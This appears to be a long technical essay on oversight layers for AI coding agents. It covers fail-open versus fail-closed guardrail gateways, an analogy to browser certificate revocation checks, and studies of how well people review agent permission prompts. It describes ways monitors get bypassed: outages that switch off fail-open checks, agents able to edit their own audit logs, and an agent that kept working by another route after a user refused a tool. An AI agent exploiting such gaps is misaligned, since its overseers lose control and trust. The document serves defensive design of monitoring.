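The case for allowing the action is strongest when the check only keeps a log. DefenseClaw starts in observe mode, where it records tool calls without blocking them, and Cisco advises at least a week of this before turning on blocking. A working gateway in observe mode would have let archive_records run, so a hook that blocked the call because the gateway was down would be stricter during an outage than in normal operation. The Prisma AIRS plugin's logging hooks have no fail-closed setting, presumably for the same reason.

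Failing open also matters only when the working check would have caught the action. DefenseClaw's default scanner matches text patterns and doesn't use a model. It might have allowed archive_records anyway, since neither the tool's name nor its inputs mention deletion.

### What an outage removes

When a shared gateway is down and its hooks fail open, every agent in the company loses the check at once. Any second check that depends on the same server or network stops working too.

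Anyone who can cause an outage can turn off the protection whenever they choose. A gateway's normal uptime is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects against an attacker. Browser makers faced the same objection when they let certificate checks fail open, as the next section describes.

Attackers can also exploit a system that fails closed, since anyone who can make the check fail or refuse can halt everyone's work. But a stoppage is easier to notice than a missing check, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave.

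The worry that users will bypass their tools is real, but an administrator can address it with an override that a person has to switch on and that expires, instead of letting every call run. Cloudflare, whose software controls employees' network access, tells customers to document in advance when they would fail open and who may authorise it. Somebody then knows that the protection is off and can turn it back on.

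The choice also needn't be the same for all calls. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* lets low-risk reads continue when a component fails, but only in cases it lists, and denies everything else. AegisAgent's alerts and incident reports run separately from the decisions, so a monitoring fault can't turn a denial into an approval. Under a rule like this, an agent could keep reading the orders table during an outage but would have to wait to call archive_records.

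Another option is a simpler local check during an outage. Cloudflare's client stores a copy of its policies and keeps enforcing them when it can't reach the company's servers. tianpan.co suggests pattern matching, a smaller local classifier or saved verdicts for requests the system has seen before. These work well for familiar calls but help little with newly connected tools, so the local check also needs a default for tools it doesn't recognise.

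DefenseClaw's default is sensible for a gateway that only observes. Once a company relies on the gateway to block dangerous actions, the default is much harder to justify for calls that change data, unless a sandbox or a restricted account limits what those calls can do. A later section calculates how much work would be lost under a stricter default, which depends on how often the gateway fails and how bad a missed action would be.

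### Keeping track of unchecked actions

A team that lets calls run without a check can still identify them later if the system marks each one in its log. Recording only "allowed" isn't enough, because a later reader can't tell whether the check approved the call or never received it. A useful entry would include the tool, its inputs, the time and why no verdict arrived. If the inputs may contain passwords, the log needs protection.

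DefenseClaw logs unusable replies in a file called `hook-failures.jsonl`, but for an unreachable gateway, Cisco's page on fail modes mentions only a printed warning. If the hook records nothing else, an unreachable gateway leaves less evidence than an unusable reply. On a build machine, where Cisco also recommends failing open, nobody may see the warning. The log file is in the user's home folder, where an agent with the user's permissions might be able to edit it, so a company would do better to send a copy to another machine.

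If the Prisma AIRS plugin's owner sets it to fail open, the hook that adds security warnings to the agent's context continues after a failed scan without adding a warning.

Someone also has to learn about the failure while it is happening. tianpan.co recommends counting every bypass as an event that can trigger an alert, instead of leaving it in a debug log. Cisco's *defenseclaw-gateway watchdog* describes a program that checks the gateway's health and sends a desktop notification when the gateway is unreachable or degraded. This suits a developer's laptop, but nobody would see the notification on an unattended server.

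A health check can also miss a failure. The gateway answers health requests without requiring a login, so it can report that it is running while rejecting the hooks' requests. A count of unchecked calls would reveal the problem because it would rise with every tool call.

Restarting a failed gateway quickly keeps the number of unchecked calls small. On Linux, DefenseClaw's initial setup doesn't install a general service to do this. Cisco supplies a sample service that restarts the gateway five seconds after a failure, but the user has to install it. Without a service like this, a gateway that crashes on Friday evening could stay down all weekend while agents keep working.

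Once the gateway is back, the team can run the recorded calls through it and have a person review any it would have blocked. This helps most when the harm is slow or reversible. Suppose archive_records moves the orders to cheaper storage and the supplier deletes them a month later. Someone reviewing the call on Monday can still bring the orders back, but only if they learn about the deletion, and the gateway may not have that information either. A review can't recall an email or a password that has already reached a stranger, so a system that fails open and reviews later should still hold calls that send data outside the company.

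Bob suggests shutting down the permission server while an agent is working to see whether the agent stops. A team that uses DefenseClaw could run the same test with a harmless call and check whether the warning, log entry and notification all appear. On Copilot CLI with strict availability turned on, the test would also show which of the conflicting statements in Cisco's documentation is right.

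## Browser certificate checks: a long record of allowing on timeout

Web browsers faced the same choice as guardrail gateways, and for years they also failed open. Before trusting a website, a browser could check with a remote server that the site's certificate was still valid. If the server did not respond, the browser usually trusted the site anyway. This check was simpler than judging an agent's action, but it ran on a huge scale. At its peak in early 2025, one operator's service handled about 340 billion queries a month, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). Browser makers and researchers also measured how often the check failed and tried several ways to replace it.

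### How a browser checks a certificate

When a browser opens a secure website, the server sends it a certificate, a signed file that links the site's domain name to a public key. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, which an impostor shouldn't have. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

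A certificate can become unsafe before it expires. If a thief copies the private key, they can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, which used to take a year or two. The owner can ask the certificate authority (CA) to revoke the certificate, but this doesn't alter the file, so the thief's copy still looks valid. As APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, the only record of the revocation is an entry in a list that the CA signs and publishes.

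Lists of revoked certificates can be too large to download before opening a page. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, by Chung, Lok and colleagues, cites examples of up to 76 MB. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser request the status of a single certificate instead.

1. The site's server sends its certificate, which contains a serial number and the address of the CA's status server.
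2. The browser sends the serial number to that address.
3. The status server returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually with a time until which the browser may reuse it.
4. The browser loads the page if the reply is "good" and shows an error if it is "revoked".

OCSP became a standard in 1999. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Internet Explorer turned it on by default in 2006, Firefox and Chrome in 2008, and Apple in 2011.

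### Why browsers went ahead without an answer

Browser engineers call failing open "soft-fail" and failing closed "hard-fail". Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, explains in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why everyone chose soft-fail. Connections to status servers sometimes fail even when there is no attack. For example, a hotel's Wi-Fi login page may need a certificate, but the network blocks all other traffic, including the status check, until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser couldn't open the login page, so the guest couldn't get online. Hard-fail would also let an attacker take down thousands of websites by overloading one status server.

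Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall* reports a commercial concern as well, that the first browser to hard-fail would lose its users to less strict ones.

Status servers failed often. From April to September 2018, Chung and colleagues sent hourly queries about 14,634 certificates to 536 status servers from six places around the world. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. At least one outage, typically lasting a few hours, affected 36.8% of the servers. During a two-hour outage at the CA Comodo, three of the six test machines couldn't get a status for about 163,000 of the million most popular sites. With hard-fail, visitors in those regions who had no saved reply would have been unable to open any of those sites. Eight status servers persistently sent replies that the researchers' software couldn't read, including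 a bare "0" and pages of JavaScript.

Successful checks could also be slow. In 2012, Langley put the median at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. Chung and colleagues cite a 2016 study with a median of only 20 milliseconds, which the study attributed mostly to delivery networks that answered on the CAs' behalf. Even so, Mozilla's *CRLite* (2020) reports that 9.9% of live queries from Nightly, the test version of Firefox, timed out over about a month. Those users waited a full second for the page to start loading and still got no certificate status.

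The 9.9% figure depends on the timeout Mozilla chose. Mozilla had earlier cut the timeout on Nightly to one second as an experiment, knowing that about 90% of queries finished successfully within that time. A longer timeout would have produced more verdicts but also longer waits.

Hard-fail would have made Firefox refuse roughly 1.7% of connections, or one in 60, almost all of them to legitimate sites. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) found that Firefox needed a live query for only 17% of its checks, because it often had a saved reply or got one from the site. The estimate assumes that 9.9% of those queries timed out. The 17% and 9.9% figures come from different years, so the estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

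According to Mozilla (2021), Firefox showed an error if the status server replied "unknown" or "try later", regardless of the user's setting for missing replies. If the request timed out, Firefox normally loaded the page, so an attacker could usually avoid the error by blocking the reply.

### An attacker can block the check

Suppose a thief steals a bank's private key, the bank revokes the certificate, and the thief runs a fake Wi-Fi network in a café. When a customer joins the network and opens the bank's site, the thief's machine answers with the revoked certificate. The browser sends its query about the certificate's status through the same network, and the thief discards it. After about a second without a reply, the browser loads the fake site.

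In the ImperialViolet post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", arguing that they work 99% of the time but only when they aren't needed. To use a stolen key, an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the status query too.

Langley also considered attackers who control traffic to the website but not to the status server, for example after redirecting the site's domain name. A live check could reach the CA in that case, but the attacker could attach a "good" reply saved before the revocation. They could also obtain a new certificate, because CAs test whether an applicant controls the site, and the attacker temporarily controls it.

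Langley's objection to soft-fail checks has an exception for signed software that arrives by email. The sender of a malicious program may have no control over the recipient's network, so the status query gets through and the check can expose a revoked signature. Soft-fail is useful there because defeating it is harder than sending an email.

Another exception concerns data the browser already has. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out that a revocation list downloaded earlier on a trusted network still works when an attacker blocks live queries, provided the CA had revoked the certificate before the download.

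### Attaching the status to the certificate

One attempted repair, called stapling, has the website's server make the query instead of the browser. The server regularly fetches a signed status from the CA and sends it with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the CA, so the CA doesn't learn who is visiting the site. The website can't forge a "good" status because the CA signs it.

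Stapling also makes short outages less important. Chung and colleagues found that status replies were valid for a median of about a week, so a site that fetched a new reply well before the old one expired could keep stapling a valid one through an outage of several hours. By spring 2018, roughly 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP stapled a status.

Stapling alone didn't stop the café attack, because browsers still accepted a certificate without a stapled status. The thief could leave out the status and block the browser's own query. Another extension, Must-Staple, fixed this by adding a mark to the certificate that requires the browser to reject the certificate unless a valid status is stapled to it. The thief can't remove the mark without breaking the CA's signature, but can still use a "good" status saved before the revocation until that status expires.

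Site owners could choose a fail-closed rule called Must-Staple, but few did. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it on 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates. Of the browsers they tested, only Firefox on desktop computers and Android enforced it.

Web server software was also unreliable. The widely used Nginx server sent no status to the first visitor after it started, so Firefox refused that connection. Apache made the first visitor wait for the status instead, but if it failed to refresh a status, it deleted the old one even when that was still valid. A brief outage at the CA could therefore make a Must-Staple site unreachable in Firefox.

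### Storing revocations on the user's device

Chrome stopped making live checks in most cases in 2012. Instead, Google compiled a list of important revocations, called a CRLSet, and sent it to users through Chrome's update system. The browser could then look up a certificate without contacting the CA. An attacker could still block updates but, as Langley noted, would have to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than only during the attack, as with a live check.

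CRLSets cover few revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) estimates that recent ones contain about 1%, or 35,000 of four million. Most revocations are administrative, as when an owner replaces a certificate early, so this figure understates how much of the danger the list covers. Google had hoped that CAs would separate urgent revocations from the rest, but Langley wrote in 2014 that this mostly hadn't happened. According to Mozilla, about half of revocations still come without a reason, and some owners probably prefer not to admit a security problem. Schanck reports that when a CA explicitly marks a certificate's key as compromised, Chrome has aimed since 2024 to block the certificate within 24 to 48 hours.

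Firefox uses CRLite, which covers every revoked certificate in the public logs where CAs record the certificates they issue. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed the design in 2017 in *CRLite*. Mozilla tried it in 2020 but found the downloads too large to give to everyone. Firefox now uses a more compact version, described in Schanck's paper.

CRLite saves space by using two filters. The first is small and flags every revoked certificate and, by chance, some unrevoked ones. Mozilla's server uses the public logs to find all the certificates that the first filter flags, and the second filter stores one bit for each, recording whether it is revoked. The browser therefore gets an exact answer for certificates that were in the logs when Mozilla built the filters.

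Suppose there are $n$ certificates, $r$ of them revoked, and the first filter wrongly flags one good certificate in $2^k$. The two filters together need about

$$1.02\left(rk + r + \frac{n-r}{2^k}\right)$$

bits. The first term is the cost of the first filter, the other two are the cost of the second, and the factor 1.02 allows for some wasted space. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's server counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. With $k = 6$, the first filter would wrongly flag about 14 million good certificates, and the total would be about 9.5 MB. Mozilla reduced the actual file to 7.0 MB by making separate filters for each issuer, since some issuers revoke far more certificates than others.

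A lookup can also report that the certificate isn't in the data, which Firefox treats differently from "not revoked". In Schanck's tests on Nightly, CRLite handled 93% of checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside the data, probably new ones and those from private CAs, and in the remaining 2% the user hadn't downloaded any data. In both cases, Firefox fell back on a stapled status, a saved reply or a live query. The share of checks that needed a live query fell from 17% to 2%. In a separate experiment, the average time to set up a secure connection fell from 172 to 143 milliseconds.

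Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users from Firefox 137 and, according to its bug tracker, later rolled it out to Android. Mozilla's 2025 article compares the two systems as follows.

| | CRLSets (Chrome) | CRLite (Firefox) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocations covered | About 1% | All in the public logs |
| Average download per day | 600 kB | 300 kB |
| Time between updates | A day | 12 hours |

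Stored revocation data is always somewhat out of date, so someone with a stolen key may have half a day before Firefox receives the revocation. But OCSP data could be out of date too, since 55% of Firefox's OCSP checks before CRLite used a saved reply, which could be days old.

A mass revocation would make the stored revocation data much larger. Schanck considers a CA with 180 million live certificates that has to revoke all 14 million it issued in one week. The CA's part of the full CRLite file would grow from 0.29 MB to 10.6 MB, so the download would be largest when users needed it urgently. Also grouping certificates by expiry date would greatly reduce this growth, and Mozilla is working on better groupings.

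### The end of the live service

Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. The CA could see from each query which website a visitor at a particular internet address was opening, and a court or government could have forced it to keep records. Running the service also took considerable resources. The shutdown therefore isn't evidence that Let's Encrypt thought soft-fail had failed.

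Let's Encrypt ended Must-Staple along with OCSP. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* set 7 May 2025 as the date from which requests for Must-Staple certificates would fail. HARICA (2026), another CA, stopped including OCSP addresses in most new certificates on 2 March 2026 and expects to close its OCSP service by 4 May 2027. It warned that some older software that requires an OCSP reply may stop working.

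During the changeover, the old default of allowing unchecked certificates was briefly visible again. A user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that current versions of Firefox accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates, because the new certificates had no address for checking their status and CRLite wasn't yet blocking them. Mozilla planned to stop live status queries for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. After that, a certificate too new for the stored data presumably passes unless the site staples a status.

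### How far the comparison applies to agents

Hard-fail would have broken working websites, and soft-fail didn't stop an attacker who controlled the network. Local data left far fewer checks without an answer. Browsers still need a default for the rest, but it now affects a few percent of connections, and an attacker can't easily increase that share during an attack.

An oversight layer can do the same for questions that have a fixed answer, such as whether archive_records still matches the fingerprint the client stored at approval, or whether security staff have withdrawn a package. As with CRLite, the lookup should return "no data" for a tool that isn't in the store, so that the layer doesn't treat an unknown tool as approved.

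A certificate's revocation status is the same for every visitor, and the CA has settled it before the browser looks it up. Whether a particular call to archive_records should run, however, depends on what the user asked for, which orders the agent has selected and what state the database is in. Nobody can compute those answers in advance and send them out in a 7 MB file, because the same call might be harmless on Monday and damaging on Tuesday, after a legal dispute has begun over some of the orders.

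A local classifier, one of the fallbacks for a gateway outage, would not need a network connection. But it could still time out or return an unreadable answer, and a model small enough to run on a laptop might make more mistakes than a remote one.

The attackers also differ in their ability to block the check. Someone using a stolen website key must already control the victim's traffic, so they can often block the certificate check too. Someone who plants instructions in a web page for an agent to read often can't interfere with the connection between the agent and its classifier, just as someone who emails a malicious program often can't interfere with the recipient's connection. A fail-open classifier can therefore still stop some of these attacks, as long as the planted text can't itself make the classifier fail.

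## Can people serve as the fallback? Approval prompts and a study of 1,053 testers

When an oversight layer has no rule, no usable verdict and no stored answer, it can still ask a person, as several of the systems described so far do. Codex stops and asks when its reviewer has refused an action and the agent finds no safer route, and Claude Code asks after three blocks in a row. The person is then the last check before the action runs, so it matters whether they read the prompt.

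### One dangerous prompt per session

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment prepared for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

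The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
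| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These counts give a rough idea of how well a person and a classifier would work together. If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the pair would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the tester had instead made the final decision on each command that auto mode blocked, 800 of the 937 would have run, and the pair would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands.

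Claude Code's own fallback is closer to the second arrangement, though it asks only after several blocks, when the user may be more attentive.

The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode failed to block, stopping 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those that auto mode blocked. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, but they provide no evidence that people catch what a classifier misses.

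Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length. The obvious explanation for the testers' decline is habituation, the gradual loss of attention to something that keeps appearing. But Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, differences between testers would explain some of the decline.

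### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the 95% Wilson interval for the human rate runs from 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance isn't the problem. The doubts are about what the test measured.

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives only the share of dangerous commands that each side blocked, and a reviewer that refused everything would score 100% on that measure. Auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% on calls from Anthropic employees, so it doesn't refuse everything, but that figure comes from a different test.

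The testers also had little to lose. Deleting a whole folder does far less harm in a practice environment than on a company's server, so some of those who approved the command may have read it and not cared. They might have been more careful with their own work. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

It also isn't clear how expert the testers were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text, while the chart that Willison describes in his comment on the study labels them developers. Either way, they didn't know the systems they were protecting as well as an engineer knows a database she has run for years.

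We also can't learn much about subtle cases from a single, clearly dangerous command. The name archive_records isn't alarming, so most people would probably approve a call to it even more readily than the commands in the study. The classifier would also be more likely to miss it, as its higher miss rate on real overeager actions suggests. But a person can ask the colleague who connected the tool, and the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

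Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make an agent safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment is good evidence against a narrower practice, common in agent use, in which people with little at stake answer a stream of routine prompts in the middle of other work.

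### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Around the launch of auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, based on Anthropic's usage data, that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions and that people grant agents more freedom as they gain experience.

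Anthropic reads the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reviewing. They may well do so, but the rate doesn't prove it. Let $d$ be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, $s$ the share of those that the user refuses, and $f$ the share of acceptable prompts that the user also refuses. The approval rate is then

$$1 - ds - (1-d)f.$$

A perfect reviewer and a nearly useless one can have the same approval rate. If 3% of prompts should be refused, a perfect reviewer refuses only those and approves 97%. If only 0.1% should be refused, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of those but also refuses 3% of the acceptable prompts, perhaps because they have thought of a better instruction, also approves about 97%. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous, as the researchers did in the tester study.

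Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The same caution applies here, since plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, the figure shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user is the best judge of whether they wanted that.

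### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which also seems to count against human review. A model graded how harmful the action was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Serious" meant a harm score of 7 or more, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

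False alarms alone could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although both modes were equally harmful. Anthropic adds that the gap held at every severity level it tested, but false alarms could explain that too, because more harmless flagged sessions would lower auto mode's share at every level.

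Users may also do different work in the two modes. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow this advice do their riskiest work with manual approval, which would raise that mode's share of serious harm even if their reviews were excellent. Randomly assigning sessions to the two modes would remove this problem.

### Habituation and overconfidence

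Researchers studied inattention to security warnings long before coding agents existed. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that people pay less attention to warnings as they are repeated. According to the study's title, varying the warnings' appearance reduces this effect. Studies of Android users found that they paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

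In a more recent study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

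Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among everyone else, which was not a significant difference.

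Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether hearing about a problem made people less careful.

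Both surveys rely on what volunteers say about themselves. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. It's harder to justify for secret files, where 21% said they often did so. Some developers may also have shifted their attention from the prompts to the agent's output, which 57% said they watch, stepping in when needed.

People can also believe they are being careful when they aren't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code with a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks that couldn't have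 exposed the problem. The study concerned finished code, not permission prompts, but a call to archive_records is similarly hard to judge because nothing about it looks wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fell into both groups.

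### A test in which people did better

People blocked far more in an experiment with everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

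Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the required actions and sent the participant the other ten actions, including all seven that went too far. A third group first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

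| | Asked about every action | Model screened first | User wrote rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who judged every action let through 94.1% of the required ones and blocked 59.6% of the excess ones, so they were telling the two apart. Of 34 people, 30 approved one excess action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it helpful. The blocking rate for the other six excess actions was 68%.

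These people may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had reason to expect more of them. The study also took only about 11 minutes, too little time for much fatigue. The two studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say which of these reasons mattered most. The actions in Yan's study also had no real consequences.

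Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to ten didn't improve blocking. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result is a reason not to assume that people review better when the software asks less often.

The third group's results are the most relevant to an oversight layer that prompts the user when it can't reach a decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group. Some participants had said before the session that the assistant should never take certain actions, but in 24 of 56 such cases they approved the action when asked. Yan concludes that "ask" isn't a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never", because it leaves the decision to a moment when people often say yes.

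*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of agents that operate websites, also found that supervision helped. It used pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms and defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for these designs, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

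### Which failures to send to a person

People seem better at judging whether an action fits their wishes than at spotting danger in a command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An oversight layer should therefore ask people for facts they know that the software lacks.

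| Why the layer can't decide | First response | When to involve a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The check timed out | Retry within a limit | If the outage continues, with one message about the outage |
| The answer was unreadable | Retry, then try a second reviewer | If the same action fails again |
| The tool is unknown | Block the tool | At once, with a question to whoever connected it |
| The user's request doesn't settle whether the action is allowed | Hold the action | At once, with a question to the user |
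| The classifier has blocked several actions in a row | Pause the agent | At once, with the refused actions and the reasons |

The person learns nothing about the action from a timeout, and has no more information than the classifier would have had. If each failed check produces a prompt, an agent that makes two checked calls a minute would generate 60 prompts in a half-hour outage. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were blocking about one dangerous command in 20. Nearly all the 60 calls would be harmless, so the user would get used to approving them. It's better to hold the calls that change something, let harmless reads continue, and tell the user once that the check is down.

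Yan built a working permission system that makes the opposite choice. It sits between an agent and an MCP server and uses a model to sort each tool by its likely consequences. The system asks the user if the model's answer is invalid, the service fails, no rule applies or the model reports low confidence. Asking is safer than running the call, but the user ends up with many questions to answer.

In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review from 14% to 11%. It also raised the share of permitted tools that the system stopped or asked about from 4% to 7%. If 50 of 1,000 tools were forbidden, the user would be asked about one or two more forbidden tools and about 28 more permitted ones. The user could still approve the forbidden tools, and would not be asked about any tool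 that the model had confidently misjudged.

An unknown tool is worth a person's attention because someone can find out what it does. It is more useful to ask that person about the tool than about each call. If the engineer who connected archive_records learns that the supplier deletes the originals after a month, she can write a rule, and nobody has to answer the same prompt for every batch of orders.

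### What the prompt should show

A typical prompt for the database example would show the tool's name and its inputs, and ask the user to allow or deny the call. To answer well, the user needs to know what would change. A better prompt might read as follows, with invented details:

> The agent wants to use archive_records on 41,200 orders in the staging database. No rule covers this tool, and nobody has confirmed whether it keeps the originals. There is a backup from 2 a.m. If you refuse, the orders stay where they are.

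The prompt includes the reason for asking, which here is a missing rule. If a check failed, the prompt should give the failure as the reason instead, so that the user doesn't mistake a network fault for a warning or a routine request. Any description from the tool's supplier should appear with the supplier's name, since the description may be wrong.

The backup matters because people weigh whether they can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users in the prompt whether an action can be undone, and giving irreversible actions a stronger warning or a second confirmation. For a local command, the software can also show the actual effect, as the Caper system does by running the command in a sandbox first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives `python3 setup.py` as an example of a command that looks routine but can run any code in the script, so the user can't tell what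 it will do just by reading the command.

There is some evidence that people review actions more closely when they can see the concrete effects. Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review, but they may just be more careful people. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether a preview of an action's effects improves decisions or only makes people more confident.

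More detail in an approval prompt isn't always better. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's displayed reasoning because of lack of time, tiredness or too much information. The prompt should show the command's effect first and leave the full command and its history one click away.

The user also needs more than one way to refuse. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. A prompt could let the user refuse just the tool ("don't use archive_records"), which leaves the agent free to move the orders with a script, or refuse the move itself ("don't move any orders today"). The oversight layer would then have to enforce the broader refusal against later actions.

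### Grouping requests and reviewing plans

An agent that archives five years of orders month by month makes 60 calls. A single prompt covering all 60 lets the user consider the job once. The approval should cover only the listed table, dates and tool, so that the agent can't use it to archive customer records too. Grouping works badly when the actions differ. If 59 items copy data and one deletes a table, the user may miss the deletion, so it should have its own prompt.

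Software could also ask fewer questions by learning from past answers, but repeated approval is a poor guide to what someone wants because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests that the software instead detect a pattern and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient, for the user to confirm. The policy then comes from one deliberate decision rather than many hurried ones.

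Reviewing the plan lets people refuse a change while refusing is still easy, before the agent has switched the application to a new table. It also uses the kind of judgment that people seem to make best. The oversight layer can then compare each action with the approved plan and ask again only when the agent departs from it. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much, 59% wanted it to check in when it left the plan, compared with 34% of other developers.

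A plan to "archive orders older than a year" may be exactly what the user wants, but they can approve it without knowing that the tool destroys the originals. Unknown tools named in a plan therefore still need a separate check. Long jobs may also need approval at intermediate stages. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Salerno and colleagues cite, 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming everything at the end.

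### A limit on the number of prompts

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more work than their reviewers can examine. It notes that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect. In his model, a reviewer handles the first $C$ requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable. After $\ell$ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

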